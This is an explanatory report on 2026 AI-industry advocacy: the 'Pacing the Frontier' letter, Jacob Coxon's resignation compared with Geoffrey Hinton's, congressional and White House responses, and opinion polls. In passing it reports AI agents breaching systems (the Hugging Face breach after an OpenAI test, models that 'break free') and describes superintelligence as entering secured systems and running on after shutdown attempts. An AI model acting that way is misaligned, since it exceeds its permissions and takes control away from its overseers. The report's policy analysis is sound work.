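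The signatories differed widely in their personal comments on the letter's website. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Sutskever warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

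This breadth made the letter newsworthy but limits what a politician can learn from it. The 1,386 insiders who signed it agreed only that governments should prepare for the possibility of slowing AI down. Sawyer signed but isn't sure that a slowdown would help, so it would be wrong to claim that all of them want one.

### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

According to the letter, "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company or country from slowing down by itself. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would be safer if both halved their speed. A company that carries on can take customers from a rival that slows down, and it avoids falling behind a rival that doesn't. Each therefore has a reason to carry on whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

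A promise to slow down would not be enough, because each company would suspect the others of cheating. The companies need someone who can detect and punish breaches, so the letter is addressed to a government. But the American government faces the same problem with China. The economist Christian Catalini saw no reason for Chinese developers to hold back just because American ones did, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories therefore asked for an international effort, and Sutskever wrote that pacing would work only if it was international.

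The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" had faced a smaller version of the problem in February, and their signatures could not bind either employer. The July signatories wanted governments to develop mechanisms that could bind companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, saw value in the signatures because they showed everyone that others recognised the problem. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

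Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed and wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." He has a point, since OpenAI had just paused its own training after the breach. But a short pause to fix its own security is much easier for a company than a long one while its rivals catch up. Amodei could have slowed Anthropic down without Washington's permission. By signing, he supported preparing for a slowdown that would also bind his competitors, which is much easier for a chief executive to accept than slowing down alone.

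### Why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it

Both companies officially endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before, pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help with work led by the US government.

Their endorsements committed the companies to very little, because the letter asked the government to act and neither company had to delay a model. They also had reason to want clearer rules, because the administration was already interfering with their products. It had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. An agreed system might have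 been easier for the companies to plan around, though neither gave that as its reason for endorsing the letter.

The endorsements make it hard to call the letter dissent, since an Anthropic employee who signed it was agreeing with the company's chief executive. The letter also criticises no company. If it had condemned the way OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief scientist could hardly have signed it. It is still insider advocacy, because people in the industry publicly called for preparations to restrain it.

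Meta's signatories came closest to dissenting from their employer. Shengjia Zhao, the company's chief scientist, signed the letter on the day the New York Times published an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In the interview, Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

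Support from executives probably helped the letter reach the government. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill the next day that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, which an ordinary engineer could not have done. But executive support also makes each signature weaker evidence of conviction. In 2024 all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter stayed anonymous. More than three-quarters of the 2026 letter's first-day signatories gave their names, probably because most of them had little to fear. One of those named, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, took a much bigger risk when he resigned that September.

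### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics suspected that large companies wanted regulation to keep out smaller competitors, which are less able to afford compliance. The Next Web notes that critics make this accusation after every safety letter from the big laboratories and that nobody has proved the motive.

Anthropic's other positions give the suspicion some support. The day before the pacing letter appeared, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Distillation helps cheaper rivals catch up, so Anthropic would profit from stopping it, even if that also improved security.

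The letter's request fits this theory less well. Limits on the most advanced AI development would first restrict the companies whose employees signed, and rivals further behind could use the time to catch up. The leaders would gain a lasting advantage only if the limits also held back those rivals. A critic can reasonably worry that they would, since nobody has designed the tools yet, but the letter doesn't propose this.

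Critics also had a financial reason for suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a technology so powerful that governments needed to control it might attract investors. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He pointed out that Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, while investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue.

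Moreno objected to Amodei's public statements in general, calling them "alarmist", and wanted him to talk more about national security. This is nearly the opposite of the charge that the warnings were advertising. Warnings of extinction are a poor way to sell shares if they frighten investors. But an investor can believe in both a small chance of catastrophe and a large chance of profit, so some may have found the warnings exciting. Anthropic's successful listing in November shows that the warnings did not ruin the sale, but it does not show that they helped.

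Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a better argument for taking the letter seriously. He told Nolan that the industry is full of bitter rivalries, which makes agreement among its employees striking. A plan that favoured Anthropic over OpenAI would not have appealed to staff at both, though the letter's plan could still have favoured both companies over everyone else. Some insiders had also given similar warnings at their own expense, as Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to do when he left OpenAI.

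A senator who cannot judge the technical claims has to consider who benefits from them, even though a self-interested warning can be true. Evidence that embarrasses the company is therefore more useful to that senator than another signature on the letter. The Hugging Face breach was such evidence, since OpenAI had no reason to invent it.

### The rival letter on open-weight models

Four days before the pacing letter, Microsoft and other companies published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It defended open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run and change it. According to Willison, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, had signed by 2 August. They argued that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. They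 also defended distillation as a normal technique. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

OpenAI signed that letter late and also endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". The two positions are compatible in principle, because a government could leave most open models alone and restrict only the most advanced research, but they are in tension in practice. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, so as open-weight models improve, an agreement among a few large companies would restrain less of the technology.

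Those who signed the open-weights letter had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains from having many developers instead of a few. The letter also gave officials who disliked pacing AI development a respectable alternative to cite. Within a week, these officials had heard from parts of the same industry that AI might need to be slowed and that openness would make it safer.

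### What Washington did

Some observers expected nothing to come of the request. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* doubted that a government so hostile to international collaboration would act. A Deseret News (2026) opinion piece said that earlier calls to slow AI had not made "the slightest difference", though it hoped that politicians might listen to people working in the field.

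The administration did start to pay more attention to AI safety. In early August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were privately working with companies on safety measures, an approach some lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc". Trump later set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. Apart from the voluntary White House accord in September, none of this placed new limits on the companies.

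The federal government also does not seem to have started a programme to develop the tools the signatories wanted, or provided new money for one. The obvious place for such work is the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found in November that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Verifying a slowdown would require a much stronger technical staff than the centre has.

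The closest thing to an international effort was a new dialogue with China. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to it in Washington in September, along with a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, Business Standard, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

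These agreements could help anyone who later tried to negotiate a slowdown, because governments that share testing methods and report accidents have some practice in checking each other's claims. But neither country has agreed to limit the speed of AI development or to work on ways of doing so.

It is also doubtful that the letter produced the dialogue. The dialogue came after the letter, and Altman had raised pacing with the White House, but no official is known to have cited the letter as a reason. An incident channel makes more sense as a response to the Hugging Face breach than to a request for pacing tools. Trump and Xi had also met in May, before the letter, and in 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The agreement on military decisions extends that 2024 agreement and has little to do with automated AI research. The letter's timing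 is weak evidence of influence, which Collier calls a "straw in the wind".

The signatories also had to compete with other reformers. Pielemeier found that the signatories of all four letters he compared wanted independent oversight, but few people had signed more than one letter and the letters had different priorities. Two of the other letters dealt with outside evaluation of AI models, while the one his own organisation had helped arrange centred on human rights. Officials who wanted to respond to the general alarm could therefore choose an easier request than pacing.

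Trump's position hardly changed. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The signatories had asked for international tools to control the pace of AI, so he was rejecting the substance of their request, whether or not he had it in mind. Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but the two countries were still arguing about American limits on chip exports, as The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.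 The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

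## Two public resignations: Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and Jacob Coxon in 2026

Geoffrey Hinton was one of the world's most famous computer scientists when he left Google in May 2023. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic after four months. Both men warned that AI could wipe out humanity. More than 1,000 people had signed the July letter six weeks before Coxon's announcement, but it was one researcher's resignation that prompted dozens of members of Congress to call for urgent action on AI. The US government imposed a binding rule on developers of the most powerful models six months after Hinton spoke, though he was at most one cause of it and the rule lasted less than 15 months. Three months after Coxon spoke, Washington had a voluntary accord and many bills that had not passed.

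### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. He had worked at Google since 2013. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which he explained his departure and said that part of him regretted his life's work. He objected to the article's implication that he had left to criticise Google. He wrote that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly".

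Hinton warned that in the near term, fake images and text might leave people unable to tell what was true, and AI could take many jobs. He had also stopped believing that it would be 30 to 50 years or longer before machines became more intelligent than people. He changed his mind partly because many copies of the same digital model can each learn something different and then pool it almost instantly by sharing the numbers that store what they have learned, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. He also noticed that language models knew far more facts than any one person, despite having far fewer connections than a human brain.

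Hinton was 75 and told the BBC that his age was another reason to retire. He and two students had sold their start-up to Google for $44 million a decade earlier, so he probably did not need the income he gave up by leaving.

Hinton asked for less than many people assumed. He did not sign the March 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, and he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". He wanted far more effort put into working out how to control AI systems that might become smarter than people.

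### The extinction statement and the government response in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it at first. Hinton headed the list, which also included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The statement contained no specific policy demands, so the three executives could sign it without agreeing to change anything at their companies.

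The British government acted quickly, but it had begun before Hinton spoke. It announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models on 24 April, a week before his interview. On 24 May, six days before the extinction statement appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. After the statement appeared, Sunak said the government was looking at the subject very carefully, and on 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain also turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tested new models with the companies' cooperation, but none of these measures imposed obligations on companies.

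Hinton told the BBC in 2024 that Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income to deal with job losses. Britain did not adopt the policy.

In Washington, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, three days after the interview, which is probably too soon for Hinton to have prompted the meeting. In July seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, including a promise to have their models tested before release. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order with a binding rule that anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

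Hinton probably deserves little of the credit for the order. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and Altman had testified to the Senate in May in favour of licensing powerful models. The order also dealt at length with fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs, which other people had been pressing the administration about for years. Hinton and the other signatories made it easier for an official to mention extinction without sounding foolish, and that may have influenced the section on powerful models. Nobody has published a draft or memo that would show whether it did.

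### The polls of 2023

Many Americans were worried about AI before Hinton spoke out. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 55% were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. A YouGov survey of more than 20,000 adults in early April found that 46% were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults between 9 and 15 May, starting eight days after Hinton's interview. They found that 61% thought AI posed a risk to humanity, while 22% disagreed. They had no earlier results for that question, so the survey cannot show whether opinion changed.

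The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed about 11,000 people each time, so chance can't explain a 14-point rise. Hinton gave his interview during those eight months, but the same period included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and millions of people used ChatGPT for the first time. Pew's question also didn't mention extinction.

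### Coxon's post and the colleagues who agreed

Coxon, a British graduate of Cambridge, worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent about three years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report. In his post on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He claimed that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

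Coxon produced no documents, but his main claim was about what his colleagues thought, which they could confirm or deny. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on 11 September that he was worried AI would "kill us all". These replies are good evidence that some AI researchers hold the belief Coxon described, but none of them tried to prove in a social media post that the belief is correct.

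A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times drew on interviews with a dozen employees of AI companies. Staff at several companies had been meeting since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and many had already concluded that the industry was moving too fast. Coxon therefore gave his colleagues an occasion to say in public what they had already been telling each other. One Anthropic employee wrote in a private chat that "Jacob took the group chat public." Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, called the outpouring "a bit of a dam break" and thought that researchers had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

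Six people told the newspaper that some employees also used the moment to urge top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Two days after Coxon's post, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

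### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he argued that AI companies must take longer over making their models more capable. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the proposal on evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with the essay, and Hassabis also backed it. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

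Amodei's essay said that companies should slow down, which went beyond the July letter's request for tools that might be needed later. Coxon may well have affected the timing of the essay, which came soon after his resignation, but its substance is harder to attribute to him. Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause AI development, and Amodei had signed the July letter. He was also under pressure from employees who had not resigned.

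The executives' agreement did not settle how fast their companies would go. Altman told OpenAI staff that week that the company was willing to slow down if rival laboratories did too. The Irish Times reported that the companies feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law.

OpenAI did make one costly decision. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report, says Altman announced that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. But delaying a listing does not in itself delay research, and Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November. On the day its shares began trading, Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters. He accused the company of planning to start recursive self-improvement as early as 2027, so by his standard it had not made the change that mattered most.

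### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report from December. The accord left room for later regulation but contained no penalty for companies that ignored it. Trump called this approach "self-policing".

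Biden made a similar agreement with seven companies in July 2023, and three months later he issued an executive order that companies had to obey. Trump seems less likely to follow the accord with a binding order. He had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and he described the accord as a "constitution" for the companies to police themselves with, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a report on an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll.

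The executives' statements, the incidents with AI agents and public alarm could have persuaded the White House to hold the signing. Coxon contributed to the alarm and perhaps to Amodei's essay, so he may have had some indirect influence. But an official who wanted to avoid regulation would also have had good reason to arrange a voluntary accord, so the accord may have replaced a stricter measure as easily as it prepared for one.

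### Congress before and after the midterm elections

The easiest effect of Coxon's post to trace is the reaction in Congress. Solender said Coxon had started the frenzy there. The next day Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called the warnings "a wake-up call to the Congress and our government" and wanted a new agency to regulate AI.

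Several proposals predated the resignation. Representative Ted Lieu was already promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" that would let people shut an AI system down. The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, had been before the House since June. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

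Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the proposal closest to Coxon's warning. Sanders announced it within days of the post, and they presented the bill on 23 September, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid releasing superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. The definition of superintelligence covers abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission and continuing to run after someone tries to shut it down. Sanders was already suspicious of the industry and had called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, but Coxon and his colleagues gave him a timely reason to introduce a bill about superintelligence.

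Congress had little chance of passing a law quickly. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House had only four days left in session before the election, and the Republican leadership planned to spend time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about 2027.

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on more than half of voters' choices. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called them a "crucial or major factor". Both results combine AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a data centre's noise and its effect on electricity bills would give the same answer as one who feared extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.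 These were among the few binding rules on the AI industry that autumn, but they were not what Coxon had campaigned for.

By December more members of Congress wanted to work on AI safety, but they disagreed about how. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its three leaders, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, had answered the September warnings by writing that "we need AI to flourish". Incoming committee leaders had opposed Gallego's idea of a select committee because they wanted to keep the subject for themselves. Khanna was planning a bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards were in place, with criminal penalties for some company employees. The rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, the danger that Coxon had stressed. Scott Wiener,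 who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, had won a House seat and wanted independently verified safety standards.

The Associated Press reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas to include in a final bill. Trump could also veto whatever the new majority passed, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

| Measure | First public step | Position in early December 2026 |
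|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026 | Pending in the House, with a rewrite under way |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Pending in both chambers |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Signed and in effect, but voluntary |
| New York City bills on testing, shutdown switches and whistleblowers | September 2026 | Heard on 5 October, with no sign of passage |
| State and local limits on data centres | Ballots of 3 November 2026 | More than 40 approved by voters, unrelated to extinction |

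### The New York City hearing

Coxon's clearest personal result was an invitation from Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, to testify on 5 October at a hearing on her package of AI bills. Gioino had described the package ten days earlier, so Coxon's testimony cannot have prompted it. But Menin introduced it after he resigned, and the publicity around him may have encouraged her. She told Gioino that the council was not trying to stifle innovation and that the city still hoped to become the "AI capital of the world".

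OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the hearing after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, testified by video.

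Coxon told the council that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system. Dugan quoted him in the Wall Street Journal as saying it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", and that this could end in extinction. His estimate of more than 50% was for losing control, while Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the death of all humans, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

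Menin asked the companies to estimate the chance of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was remotely acceptable. She did not say that OpenAI would stop if the risk proved to be that high, and nobody at the hearing had the power to make her say so.

Menin's package would also let people harmed by AI sue its developers in certain circumstances. Coxon thought a kill switch might help in the short term, but that only slowing the development of frontier models would be enough. A city council can hardly order that, since most of the development happens elsewhere. Menin hoped New York's rules would spur the federal government to act.

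The council did pass a binding technology rule that autumn. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reported that it voted 44 to 5 on 12 November to forbid businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same product, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Menin sponsored that bill too, and Coxon had no known part in it. The bill dealt with a familiar harm that a city consumer agency can investigate, which may be why it moved faster than the bills on rogue AI.

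### The polls of autumn 2026

At least five national polls asked Americans about AI in the second half of September, and two more appeared in October.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
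| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults online | Is AI's effect on society negative or positive? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
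| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Could future AI systems threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | September, published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Published in October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

The wording of these poll questions greatly affects the results. Ipsos conducted both the Reuters and ABC polls, but 39% of respondents in the Reuters poll thought AI was bad for society, compared with 57% in the ABC poll. Half of the Reuters respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. The Straits Times reported the Reuters results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quoting the two figures in sequence would seem to show a sudden fall in AI's popularity.

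Support for a slowdown depends just as much on the question asked. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Reuters found that 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad one. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly concluded that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. A politician could cite anything from 30% to 77% as public support for restraint.

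Kommersant reported that 63% of Americans see a real risk that AI will destroy humanity, but it got that figure by adding up the first three answers in the Politico poll, including the 26% who called the risk moderate. In ABC's poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, fairly close to the 37% in Politico's who chose "significant" or "almost certain". The 63% total is also very close to the 61% that Reuters and Ipsos found in May 2023 with a different question, so it doesn't suggest a large change in three years.

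Few of the questions polled in September had been asked before. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. It describes this as little changed since March, despite the Hugging Face breach, the July letter and Coxon's resignation in between. Distrust of government policy on AI was also common before Coxon resigned. In a CBS and YouGov poll of 2,064 adults in mid-May, two-thirds doubted that such policy would make sure people used AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

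Over the longer period from 2023 to 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the large gap between Democrats and Republicans shown in the table. 72% of left-leaning respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 61% on the right. The Blaze emphasised how closely the two sides agreed, and the same share of each, 17%, thought this outcome was almost certain. If Coxon had persuaded people regardless of party, concern should have risen among conservatives too. Trump's enthusiasm for AI is a more likely reason for the difference.

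### Whether the September rise was real

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who called AI's effect on society negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. The rise is consistent with Coxon and the executives having alarmed the public, but it may be due to chance.

Suppose that both polls had 1,277 respondents and that each was a simple random sample. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from one pair of samples to another, comes from the two shares and the sample size:

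√(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 6.8. If opinion had not changed, pollsters would still see a gap of three points or more, in either direction, about 12% of the time. They would need roughly 2,000 people in each poll to reduce the margin to three points.

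The published margin of error of 3 points applies to a single figure, and the difference between two polls has a larger margin. The uncertainty is probably greater than even that larger margin, since online respondents aren't a simple random sample and pollsters have to weight their answers. The figures are consistent with a true rise of three points and also with no rise.

Polls from October and November don't settle it. ABC's question was different, and the exit poll asked about votes.

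### What else could have changed opinion

Even if the rise was real, it had several possible causes besides Coxon. Companies disclosed more incidents with AI agents after the Hugging Face breach. The August reading came after OpenAI's first disclosure, so the 36% probably already included some of the effect of that breach, but later incidents could have raised the figure further. The ABC poll offers some support for this explanation, because 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, as the agents had done, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

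Coxon's effect on public opinion is almost impossible to separate from that of the executives' statements. The Politico poll began on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, and Reuters, CBS and the Economist polled later. A survey between 9 and 11 September might have measured Coxon's effect alone. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but this gives little indication of how many had heard of Coxon. If Coxon influenced when Amodei published his essay, he was also partly responsible for the executives' effect on the public.

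Election candidates spent the autumn arguing about data centres, electricity prices and jobs, and two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the AP-NORC poll found concern in both parties about AI's impact on jobs, and little confidence in either party to manage the technology. A voter could dislike AI for these reasons without hearing about superintelligence. Quinnipiac also found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents, which Coxon's warnings were mostly about.

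Coxon's effect on Congress is much better documented than his effect on the public. Members cited the warnings when they called for action. The polls can't isolate his influence, and answers to the question with the longest gap between readings in 2026, which Quinnipiac asked in March and September, hardly changed.

### Credibility and sacrifice

A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is one person's opinion, but many legislators hear from people predicting disaster and cannot check a claim about 2030. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI and agreed that Congress needed to understand the subject better, so an extreme prediction can fail to convince a politician and still help put its subject on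 the agenda.

Hinton was less open to this objection. He had decades of published work behind him, and he had changed his mind even though his reputation rested partly on the technology he now feared. He also said less about dates and gave his former employer credit. Coxon was young, had spent only four months at Anthropic and accused two companies of recklessness. Colleagues confirmed his account, which made up for much of his lack of fame because reporters did not have to rely on one unknown researcher's word for what the industry believed.

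Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning but kept his shares in OpenAI. Anthropic's staff had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, and he left about two months before that point. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he had kept the OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said that he liked money. After ridicule on social media, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

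The exchange made Coxon look inconsistent, but it is weak evidence that he had been exaggerating. His OpenAI shares would probably lose value if governments acted on his warnings, so while he planned to keep the money, he had a financial reason to say nothing. Critics who suspect that AI companies exaggerate dangers to attract investors could argue that his warnings served his financial interest, though he wanted the companies to slow down and called their race insane.

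Coxon also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. He did not rule out going back. Hubinger and Marks had given much the same warning without resigning, and they could still see what Anthropic was building. But they spoke after Coxon did, and his departure made the news. By November he thought that only political action would slow the companies down and that technical research would take too long. He was probably more useful for that purpose outside the laboratories, at least while his knowledge of them remained recent.

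## Dismissals of AI researchers at Google and OpenAI

Coxon left Anthropic by choice, but other AI researchers have lost their jobs after disputes with their employers. Google parted with Timnit Gebru in December 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models, and dismissed her colleague Margaret Mitchell two months later. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, and accused all four of mishandling information. The dispute with Google made Gebru's paper famous, though the company went on to build larger models. The 2026 dismissals reportedly frightened OpenAI staff, yet outside evaluators gained more access to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn.

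### Timnit Gebru and the disputed paper

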